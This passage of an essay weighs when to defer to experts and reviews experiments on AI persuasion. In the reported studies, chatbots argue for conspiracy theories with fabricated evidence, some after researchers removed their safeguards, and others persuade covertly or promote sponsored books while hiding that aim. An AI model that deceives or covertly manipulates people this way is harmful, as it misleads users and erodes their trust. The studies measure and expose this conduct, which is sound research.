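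Assent in this sense may well make laws more legitimate, but it has little to do with whether a belief is true. A reader who accepts each step of Niemitz's argument about the calendar has fully assented to the false claim that three centuries of history were invented. Vaidya grants that Huemer's conclusion is right in a very limited set of cases. The two mostly address different questions, since Huemer asks how a person can avoid error and Vaidya asks what makes someone a full participant in a public decision.

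### Friedman's defence of the intelligent amateur

In a 2025 reply to Huemer on accuracy, the economist David Friedman recommends finding intelligent advocates on each side, discarding those who turn out to be dishonest or incoherent, and judging the arguments of those who remain. Much of this takes no special knowledge. For example, if someone argues that the death penalty fails to deter murder because states that have it have more murders, a careful reader can ask whether those states adopted it because they had more murders. An advocate who never mentions that possibility is either careless or dishonest.

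Another of Friedman's examples comes from a report by the UN's climate panel. Its summary projected that severe storms would make up a larger proportion of tropical cyclones. He found in the full report that this was because there would be fewer weak storms. If 20 of 100 storms are severe and the number of weak storms falls from 80 to 60, the proportion of severe storms rises from 20% to 25%. A reader doesn't need training in meteorology to see that the proportion can rise without any increase in the number of severe storms. Friedman concludes that the summary was deliberately biased, but the omission alone isn't enough to establish a motive.

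Finding a flaw in an argument is also weaker evidence against its conclusion than it feels. Almost every popular view, true or false, has some careless defenders, and readers who look harder for mistakes on the side they dislike will find more there. Friedman's method works best for readers who check both sides equally hard and know how often they have missed mistakes.

His more convincing argument is that few experts know enough to settle a whole controversy. A climatologist can predict temperatures better than he can, but a judgement about climate policy also depends on economics and crop yields. Huemer agreed in a comment that climate scientists are not experts on the human effects of warming. A layperson can therefore defer to several kinds of expert but must still combine their answers without an expert to defer to.

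Friedman also thinks Huemer underestimates bias, since experts may suffer socially or professionally for reaching an unpopular conclusion. Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, arguing that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts are not free of novices' biases. If he is right about a question, deferring to experts on it gains nothing. But an expert and a novice can share a bias and still differ greatly in what they know, and his evidence about uncertain judgements is a poor guide to whether an archaeologist can date a pot.

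Huemer replied that he and Friedman hardly disagreed. Friedman was advising people as clever and knowledgeable as himself, and Huemer accepted that such people should think issues through. But he expected the great majority, including most people interested in these controversies, to get them wrong. Readers must then decide which group they belong to, and overconfident readers will put themselves in the group Friedman was advising. Practicing on settled questions, as Alexander suggested, would be a better guide than their opinion of their own intelligence.

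### Thinking for other people's benefit

A person who gains nothing in accuracy by thinking for themselves may still help others by doing so. In *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, Dellsén asks why you should bother to make up your own mind when, for almost any public question, you could consult someone at least as reliable as you are.

Dellsén rejects two answers that appeal to your own benefit. The first is that you can only understand something by thinking it through yourself. He agrees that understanding takes thought, but denies that it requires judging whether the claims are true. A student can grasp a teacher's explanation of how the spread of a virus depends on the number of people still susceptible without questioning the teacher. If Dellsén is right, the value of understanding is a weaker objection to Huemer than it first seemed, because people can defer and still understand.

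The second answer is that independent thinkers disagree more, which leads people to look for more evidence. Dellsén replies that independent thinking can just as well reduce disagreement, when people who had been copying a mistaken minority judge for themselves and join the majority. Disagreement can also waste effort. In late nineteenth-century Germany, the followers of Hermann von Helmholtz and Ewald Hering spent decades arguing about human vision and gave little attention to compromise theories. The dispute faded around the 1920s as Hering and his keenest followers reached the end of their careers.

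Dellsén argues that experts' agreement is more informative to everyone else when they think independently. Climate scientists who merely copied a few powerful colleagues would add no more evidence than followers who repeat a guru's views.

Suppose a leading specialist is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions, and two junior colleagues are each right 70% of the time on their own. The colleagues can copy the specialist or judge independently.

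| | Copying | Judging independently |
|---|---|---|
| Each colleague is right | 80% | 70% |
| The majority is right | 80% | 83% |
| All three agree | always | 41% of the time |
| They are right when all three agree | 80% | 96% |

When the colleagues judge independently, their own beliefs become less accurate, but the majority view becomes slightly more accurate. A layperson can also see which answers deserve the most confidence, because the colleagues no longer agree automatically. With ten such colleagues instead of two, the majority would be right about 93% of the time.

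The argument explains why experts should not all defer to the most distinguished person in their field. As Dellsén says, it gives most people no reason to investigate climate science themselves, since the experts' independence would be pointless if nobody relied on their consensus. The argument may not even require the experts to believe their own conclusions. The two junior colleagues could each report what their own work suggests while privately believing the majority view. Laypeople would then get the benefit shown in the table, and the colleagues' own beliefs would be no less accurate.

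### Whether uncritical deference is rational

Levy takes deference much further in his book *Bad Beliefs*, where he argues that people who defer fairly unquestioningly to their own community's authorities are generally rational, even if those authorities reject well-established science. According to Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, he bases this on how human culture accumulates knowledge. People copy one another more than other primates do, even copying steps that look pointless. This sometimes makes them less efficient, but it lets them inherit techniques that nobody could have invented alone.

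On this view, a creationist who trusts a preacher and a city-dweller who trusts a science programme reason in much the same way, but one is luckier in their sources. The comparison is a useful corrective for people who accept evolution but can't explain the evidence. But Worsnip objects, in Simpson and Handfield's paraphrase, that creationists know many other people disagree with them, including some in their wider community. Levy therefore has to explain why it is rational to give so much more weight to the people on one's own side.

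Levy illustrates the danger of not deferring with the example of some nineteenth-century colonial explorers who dismissed advice from indigenous people about food that could have saved their lives. Simpson and Handfield reply that these explorers relied on other people for navigation and much else, and that their mistake was to trust only their own group.

Simpson and Handfield also imagine a follower of a doomsday cult whose leader has announced a date for the end of the world. When the date passes, the leader says the real one is a year later. An outsider with apparently good credentials tells the follower that the group is a cult. The follower can't fault the leader's astronomy, and the group respects the leader as much as ever, but the follower can see that the leader keeps changing the story to fit events. Simpson and Handfield think the rational response is to stop deferring.

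They are right about this case, and Levy's criticism of Goldman leaves out that the follower needs only a calendar to see that the prediction failed. Levy recommends only "relatively" unquestioning deference, which leaves room for such exceptions. But he then needs to say when people should question an authority, and that is close to what his opponents teach. Simpson and Handfield say that people make judgements like the follower's successfully "with some regularity", but they don't estimate how often the same suspicion leads someone to abandon a good doctor.

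People in Levy's creationist community may deserve no blame for their beliefs, even if the policy they follow leads them to false ones. Worsnip thinks distrust of genuine experts can sometimes be rational too, but only with good evidence of bias or conspiracy.

### What helps a person and what helps a community

Levy argues from the benefits of copying for humanity to what one person should believe today. But a habit can benefit a community while making some of its members less accurate, as the junior colleagues' independence did. Simpson and Handfield compare this to a problem in designing learning programs, which have to divide their effort between using what they have already learned and exploring for something better. People choosing restaurants face the same problem. A diner who always goes to the best-reviewed restaurant will usually eat well, but if everyone does this, nobody will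 discover a better one. Someone who tries an unknown restaurant will probably have a worse meal but give everyone else useful information.

The value of another person who questions things depends on how many a community already has. A community in which everyone copies each other needs more such people, while one full of amateur theorists may need fewer. No single rule about critical thinking can therefore suit every community, and a community's needs don't determine what any particular member should believe.

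Worsnip also points out that widespread deference has drawbacks. Consensus views have often turned out to be false when someone challenged them, and people who always defer may never learn to reason well. Whether these drawbacks make it irrational for one person to defer on one occasion depends on a disputed theory that people should believe whatever has the best consequences for knowledge. On the rival view, a person should believe what their evidence supports, even if being stubborn would help people as a whole learn more.

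Vaidya fears that if everyone took Huemer's advice, eventually nobody would be left who could justify the accepted answers. Huemer addresses laypeople, so existing experts could carry on, but every future expert starts as a layperson and has to begin assessing arguments at some point. Friedman expects that if everyone took the advice, partisans would fight over who counts as an expert by controlling research funding, promotions and journals. This is a serious risk, but people who judge arguments for themselves give partisans a similar incentive to invest in persuasive arguments.

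Levy would rather improve the sources people rely on than teach them to choose between experts. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller's reputation, trade associations and government regulation helped them judge whom to trust, and he wants similar institutions for information. Simpson and Handfield support this aim, but point out that somebody has to decide which sources such institutions should promote. Those people will need to examine track records, methods and conflicts of interest, often in fields where they are not experts.

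## Whether true arguments persuade better than false ones

Alexander ignores arguments about the Bronze Age because he thinks a false one would convince him as easily as a true one. If false arguments convince most people as easily as true ones on most subjects, they also lose little by ignoring arguments. Researchers can test whether true arguments persuade better by arguing for both true and false claims and comparing how much listeners change their minds.

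Truth advantage is how much more often persuaders succeed, or how much further they move people, when arguing for true claims than for false ones. The smaller it is, the closer the likelihood ratio of a convincing argument is to 1, and the less people lose by refusing to update on such an argument.

Comparing human speakers is difficult because those who argue for true claims may be better or worse at arguing than those who argue for false ones. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make the comparison easier because one model can argue either side with thousands of people.

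### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. An AI then argued for or against the theory in a typed conversation, usually five to ten minutes long, and the participant rated the theory again.

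A fact-checking AI with web access rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth. In three of the experiments, the AI making the arguments was allowed to invent evidence whichever side it was on.

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for a conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against one. Allowing for sampling error, the results are consistent with anything from a one-point advantage for the truth to a four-point advantage for falsehood. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, which argued for conspiracy theories just as readily, and belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. On average, participants in the two experiments moved about as far towards false conclusions as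 towards true ones.

One participant in the second experiment began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supported the claim with fabricated evidence, and the participant finished the conversation 99% sure.

Participants in the first experiment also rated the strength of the AI's arguments from 1 to 5. The ratings averaged 4.11 when the AI argued for the conspiracy theory and 3.84 when it argued against it. Participants thought the AI arguing for the theory gave them more new information and was more collaborative, and they did not find it noticeably more biased. Anyone who judged the theory by how strong the arguments seemed would have slightly favored the false side.

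This may be because the participants had chosen theories they half believed, so an AI that argued against the theory was contradicting them. The ratings are also less reliable than the changes in belief. When Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments, counting only the conversations in which the AI did as instructed, they reported better overall ratings for the AI that argued against the theory, which is hard to reconcile with their first two experiments.

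### A likelihood ratio for large changes of mind

In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against a false theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one, a difference the averages conceal. Small shifts were more common among those who heard the case for the theory.

If arguing against the theory counts as arguing for the truth, being moved 40 points or more has a likelihood ratio of 16/7, or about 2.3, in favor of the argument being true. Being moved less than 40 points has a ratio of 84/93, or about 0.9, so it is almost no evidence either way.

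A ratio of 2.3 justifies a much smaller change of mind than the one these people made. Someone who goes from 50% to 90% has multiplied their odds by 9. If all they know is that an argument moved them that far, they should be at about 70%. They would need another reason to go further, such as having checked the facts themselves.

The figure of 2.3 is rough, because with about 550 people on each side, sampling error alone would allow anything from about 1.6 to 3.3. The researchers also decided to look at large shifts only after collecting the data, although in the later experiments, too, more of these shifts were towards the truth.

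Part of the difference may come from the rating scale. Someone who starts above 60 cannot rise by 40 points, and someone who starts below 40 cannot fall by 40. Since the average starting point was 55, more people could probably have fallen by 40 points than risen by 40.

The experiments also can't separate the effect of truth from the effect of arguing for doubt, because the true side almost always argued that a secret plot did not exist. People may find it easier to drop a suspicion than to become sure of one, in which case arguments for a true conspiracy theory would also produce few large shifts in belief. Testing this would require theories that turned out to be true, such as the Watergate cover-up, and listeners who didn't know the outcome.

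Finally, the ratio depends on both sides having equally skilled advocates and on people hearing each side equally often. The researchers arranged this, but nobody does in ordinary life. As Gwern Branwen's example showed, how often people argue for true and false claims matters as well as how convincing their arguments are. If false theories attract more persistent advocates, a reader will come across more convincing cases for them, and the ratio will be lower.

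### Corrections and honest persuaders

Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then learned that the AI might have misled them, and talked to a second AI that rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had become 99% sure about the chemicals ended at 10%.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers also corrected false claims by the AI that had argued against the theory, and people's belief in the theory stayed low afterwards. An argument that still convinces people after a competent critic has examined its claims is therefore better evidence than one that convinces them on first hearing. But unlike Alexander with Velikovsky, participants received corrections straight after the conversation, and in the first three experiments the researchers also warned them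 that the AI had probably misled them.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. The table gives the results for this and the other experiments. The last column shows the share of the AI's checkable claims supporting the conspiracy theory that a fact-checking AI rated false.

| AI model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
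|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |

Instructing the AI to be accurate cut its effect by about two-thirds when it argued for a conspiracy theory, but made little difference when it argued against one. Some of the drop came from the AI failing to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to, often because it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was about 64% of the standard model's.

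Costello and colleagues point out that a persuader can mislead without saying anything false, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, as Niemitz did with his chapel in Aachen. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for the theory raised belief by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 in the third. Checking each claim in an argument is therefore only a partial defence, because the claims can all be true while the conclusion is false.

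The fourth experiment used four models that were among the most advanced at the time. Three of them changed people's beliefs more than GPT-4o had, both when arguing for the theories and when arguing against them. Claude had the largest effect when arguing for the theories, although a smaller share of its claims were false than of Grok's or Gemini's. Neither Claude's results nor Grok's suggest that true arguments regain an advantage when the persuader is more capable.

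OpenAI's GPT-5.2, by contrast, followed the instruction to promote the theory in only about a fifth of conversations. It usually argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points among people who were supposed to hear the case for it. Being convinced by a persuader like this is good evidence that a claim is true, because it mostly doesn't argue for false theories. Listeners can rely on that evidence without being any better at spotting bad arguments, but they need to know which kind of persuader they are dealing with.

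### A quiz with known answers

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found what looks like a much larger truth advantage. They paid people to answer ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted about each question with a persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human persuaders earned extra money for succeeding.

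Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong, a ratio of 1.9. Most of this apparent advantage for the truth came from what people already knew, since people who took the quiz alone chose the right answer 70.2% of the time. Someone who ignored Claude completely would therefore have agreed with it about 70% of the time when it was right and 30% when it was wrong, a ratio of 2.4.

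A better test compares the number of answers the persuader changed with the number it could have changed. Accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points when Claude argued for the right answer and fell by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. But only 30% of answers were wrong to begin with, so Claude corrected about 41% of the wrong answers. The other 70% were right, and Claude changed about 22% of those to wrong ones. The next table repeats this calculation for the human persuaders and for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model that Liu and colleagues tested in a second study with a partly different set of questions.

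| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Share of wrong answers corrected | Share of right answers spoiled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70% | 26% | 11% | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 41% | 22% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75% | 34% | 23% | 1.4 |

These figures are approximate because they assume that nobody switched away from the answer the persuader wanted. They suggest that people were about 1.9 times as likely to change their answer after talking to Claude when it was right as when it was wrong. This ratio is close to the 2.3 from the conspiracy experiment, though the two measure different things.

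Even so, if Claude argued for right and wrong answers equally often, most changes of mind were mistakes. Claude corrected 12.2 answers for every 15.1 it spoiled, so only about 45% of the changes were improvements. The likelihood ratio of 1.9 favoured Claude's answer, but people who disagreed with Claude had started out right 70% of the time. Multiplying the prior odds of 30 to 70 by 1.9 gives odds of about 45 to 55 that a change was an improvement. Quiz takers who refused to change any answer would have scored 70%, slightly better than the roughly 69% that people scored with Claude's mixture of help and deception.

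Part of the ratio may also reflect differences between listeners. People who know an answer are harder to talk out of it than people who guessed, and those who know are mostly right. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that starting near 70% accuracy left less room for improvement than for harm, and suggest using questions that people get right about half the time.

The conspiracy experiments come closer to this, because the participants were unsure of the theories they chose and knew less that could help them resist a false argument. On average, false arguments persuaded them as well as true ones did. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that truth had an advantage only when listeners were already confident of their answers.

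Liu and colleagues also found that quiz takers became harder to mislead as the quiz went on. Their agreement with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while their agreement with its right answers did not fall reliably. People who had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it later agreed with Claude less often, 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. A person who can answer a few questions independently can use them to judge a source on the others. But someone who hears a single argument on a subject they know nothing about has no such questions.

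### Facts and things that look like facts

People respond to the content of an argument. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed, and removed one feature of the conversation at a time. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, the effect fell to 3.8 points. Halving the length of its replies or presenting the conversation as a debate made no clear difference.

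Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference either, although the experiment could have missed a modest one. Yudkowsky's argument about selected evidence implies that listeners should be more cautious when they learn that a speaker is an advocate. These listeners may have discounted the AI's facts too little after being told, or assumed from the start that it was trying to persuade them.

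The AI in *Just the Facts* argued only against conspiracy theories, so the experiment shows that people need reasons but doesn't show that they can tell good reasons from bad ones. The first two conspiracy experiments suggest that invented facts work about as well as real ones. Hardly anyone can check a dozen specific claims during a five-minute conversation.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, reached a similar conclusion about politics. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with an AI that was trying to persuade them. The researchers compared instructions to the AI, such as to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or concentrate on facts and evidence. The instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for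 a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The changes that made the AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions the researchers identified made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of fewer than six claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

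The inaccurate claims were probably a side effect of producing so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information and found no increase in persuasion. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But they also found no sign that inaccurate claims persuaded people more, after controlling for the total number of claims.

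In the third conspiracy experiment, by contrast, restricting the AI to accurate claims greatly weakened its case for false theories. The difference in subject may explain this apparent conflict. Plenty of accurate facts support each side of a question about taxes or housing, so a persuader has little need to invent any, but few support the claim that the moon landing was a hoax. Political opinions are also not simply true or false, so Hackenburg and colleagues' results can't show whether true conclusions are more persuasive than false ones. They do suggest that the number of facts an arguer can produce is a poor guide to how accurate those facts are.

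An older experiment suggests that people can notice some bad reasoning. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed nearly 1,200 Americans news headlines and trivia statements, with an AI's verdict on whether each was true. Some verdicts came with an explanation written by GPT-3, a much earlier model. Deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones, but people found explanations less credible when the conclusion did not follow from them.

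One of the paper's examples is a reason to be cautious about the first result. It labels the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. If the label was also wrong in the experiment, anyone who believed the "deceptive" explanation was right. The finding about logic is still useful, since a listener who knows nothing about the subject can often see that a conclusion doesn't follow. But this check wouldn't catch the mistake in Niemitz's calendar argument, which is in a premise.

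### Whether people are gullible

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are not gullible. Costello and colleagues cite him to support the idea that people recognise strong arguments and give them more weight than weak ones, which may help explain why mass persuasion is so difficult. If true claims also have more and better evidence behind them, they should tend to be more persuasive than false ones.

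Several of these results support the first part of this view. People's views shifted much less when the AI gave them no evidence, and quiz takers rejected most of the wrong answers that Claude argued for. The results fit the second part less well. True claims may have better evidence, but an advocate who can invent evidence, or choose it carefully, can make up much of the difference. Listeners can therefore reasonably look for strong evidence and still end up believing something false.

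Mercier's view may also hold better outside an experiment, where people can ask someone else, look things up or wait. Participants in the conspiracy experiments gave their second rating immediately after the conversation, without hearing from anyone who disagreed. A week of ordinary life might have reversed some of the change, as the corrections did, but participants might also have looked for more material supporting the theory.

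Many people evidently became more confident in a conspiracy theory without being ready to recommend it in public. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after talking with the AI, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22. When the AI argued for a theory, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by less than 9 points, whichever model was used.

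If people behave this way with real posts, ordinary acquaintances repeat the true conclusions they have come to believe more readily than the false ones. Hearing a claim from them is then some evidence for it, even if the arguments for true and false conclusions are equally convincing. The same does not hold for committed advocates, who share their conclusions as widely as they can.

### When being convinced is informative

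The likelihood ratio depends partly on who is arguing. When GPT-4o had to be accurate, it moved people more than twice as far towards true conclusions as towards false ones. A speaker who would lose a licence, a court case or a reputation by making things up is more like that, while an anonymous writer who risks nothing is more like GPT-4o when it could invent evidence. Listeners can often find out which kind of speaker they are dealing with, even if they can't judge the argument.

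Someone who still finds an argument convincing after reading the best reply to it also has better evidence that it is right than someone who has read only one side. This doesn't help much for readers who side with whichever author they read last, as Alexander did.

Being convinced by an argument is better evidence that its conclusion is true on subjects where few facts can be found to support a false one. It is hard to make a long, accurate case that a bridge will hold twice the load it can, because engineers can calculate the answer. In ancient history, diet and the causes of political events, there are so many facts that a patient advocate can build an impressive case for almost anything by selecting true ones.

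Listeners who know something about the subject have the most reason to trust their own reaction, because false arguments repeatedly conflict with what they know. Being stubborn is different from being able to tell true arguments from false ones. In Costello and colleagues' study, people who trusted AI changed their minds more whichever side the AI argued, and frequent users changed theirs less. A listener who resists true and false arguments equally learns no more about whether an argument is true from being persuaded by it.

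For the beliefs Alexander had in mind, even a ratio of 2.3 would change little. Someone who gives Velikovsky a 2% chance of being right and then finds his book very persuasive should go up to about 4.5%, and can reasonably keep believing historians. But someone who gives a claim a 40% chance should go up to about 60%. If they refuse to update, they will go on thinking the claim is probably false when it is probably true. Refusing to change one's mind is therefore sensible for far-fetched theories but does more harm on open questions, unless the persuader is free to make things up.

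## Whether declining to listen protects people from skilled persuaders

Someone who has decided not to change their mind about a subject still has to decide whether to listen to arguments about it. Alexander prefers not to hear arguments about the Bronze Age, and keeps his view if he has to hear one. Avoiding the conversation removes the risk of being persuaded despite that decision, but it also prevents a person from learning anything from it.

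### Debaters and fundraisers against AI

Listening is riskier when the persuader is very good. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

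The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. Other persuaders had qualified through a tournament with 1,154 entrants or were professional canvassers.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved people (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
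| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved people by about 13 points, while the best of the 275 humans who argued in the first two experiments moved them by an estimated 9.9. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

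In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence on average and the AI by 21.3 pence.

People may be harder to persuade when more than a pound is at stake. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much to give a malaria charity if they won £97 in a lottery. Discussing the decision with ChatGPT or another person did not change how much they gave. But those conversations were meant as advice, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues had told their AI to raise money.

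### Trying to answer every point

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began to appear in less than a second, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back and coached 43 of them over two four-hour sessions. The debaters practised against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the listener's view, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. The coaching improved their results by about one point, which may be due to chance. But when the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than the coached debaters.

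Slowing the AI changed several things at once, so this comparison doesn't prove that the number of claims made the difference. But across the different groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved people. The number of claims also helps explain why halving the AI's replies made no clear difference in *Just the Facts*. Costello and colleagues found that the shorter conversations still contained about two-thirds as many claims.

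A listener who tries to answer every point will fall behind. A champion debater who wrote one ordinary message in reply to each of the AI's 37 claims would need nearly an hour, but the conversations lasted 14 minutes. If the AI makes six claims in each reply and a listener can deal with two, 24 claims are left unanswered after six replies. An equally fast AI arguing for the opposite conclusion would also leave 24. The number of unanswered claims therefore reflects how fast the AI writes, and with a likelihood ratio of 1, it isn't evidence for either conclusion.

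Listeners can't make up for this by noticing which claims are false. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

A better approach is to ask for the single strongest argument and check it properly. People can also ask for a written case instead of a conversation and read it at their own pace. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study of political persuasion found that conversations with two AI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Neither approach removes the risk, since the slowed AI still moved people by nearly ten points, which was most of its original effect.

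### Listening without being persuaded

The people in these experiments had not resolved to keep their views. The nearest evidence on whether such a resolution would work comes from people who know what a persuader is trying to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points without any notice and by 13.1 when it was labeled as an AI. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. They moved by 6.3 points on average.

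This effect is much larger than the one in *Just the Facts*, where telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no clear difference. Reading that a chatbot has instructions to hide its purpose is probably more alarming than hearing that it will try to persuade you. The topics also differed, with one experiment covering policies and the other conspiracy theories.

A shift of 6.3 points isn't necessarily a mistake. The chatbot relied on facts and evidence, and a listener who knows that an advocate has selected the facts should usually give them less weight, but not ignore them. But Alexander's policy requires a shift of zero, and people who had read the instructions given to the chatbot still shifted by considerably more than that. Someone determined not to change their mind might shift less.

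Arguing back may help people resist persuasion. Those who read the instructions reported more counterarguing, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured this after the change in attitude, so they can't say which caused which. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and his colleague Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with what they believed was either an AI or another person. An AI wrote the replies in both cases and always argued against the participant's original view. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

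Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in trying to change an AI's mind, because they think it has either no real opinions or fixed ones. When another person disagrees with them, they defend their position and so go over their own reasons for it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that an AI label made no difference doesn't contradict this, because at least 98% of their participants realised they were talking to a chatbot even without the label. A result they cite from Boissin and colleagues is harder to reconcile. In that study, AI conversations about conspiracy theories were about equally persuasive whether people thought their partner was an AI or a human. Perhaps arguing back matters more on questions of taste, where the listener's own reasons are most of the evidence, than on questions where the AI can supply facts the listener has never heard.

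If Tomaino is right, copying Alexander's way of ending an argument is risky. Alexander agrees that the argument makes sense and then doesn't believe it. Someone who does this with a chatbot doesn't raise the objections that might have helped them keep their view. They could instead type out their reasons for disagreeing, even if they don't expect the chatbot to concede anything.

People may also be less inclined to avoid an AI. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing political message, and more willing to seek more information about it, when they thought an AI had written it.

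### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

An experiment that assigns people to a persuasive conversation can't show how often they would have avoided it. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to get closer to ordinary chatbot use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

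Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's attitudes are spread). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as far. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Kalla points out that a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation, and infers that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies. This is plausible, and the covert result is reassuring about one way of getting around people's reluctance to listen. But people in the covert group didn't know that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, so they never declined to listen. The chatbot also had to wait for them to mention one economic policy, which many people may seldom do.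 The effect may be small because the chatbot had few chances to argue, rather than because people resisted its arguments.

Kalla also assigned people to the open conversation, so the results don't show how many would have turned it down. To find that out, a researcher would have to offer people the conversation, make it easy to refuse, and compare everyone who received the offer with people who did not.

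A chatbot with a broader aim would also have more opportunities to persuade people. One that wanted people to distrust their government could try to persuade them in conversations about taxes, hospitals, schools or the news. When people use a chatbot to shop, they bring up the subject of what to buy themselves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book with help from a chatbot, and found that instructing the chatbot to promote sponsored books changed which ones people picked. In one version of the experiment, the chatbot was also told to hide what it was doing.

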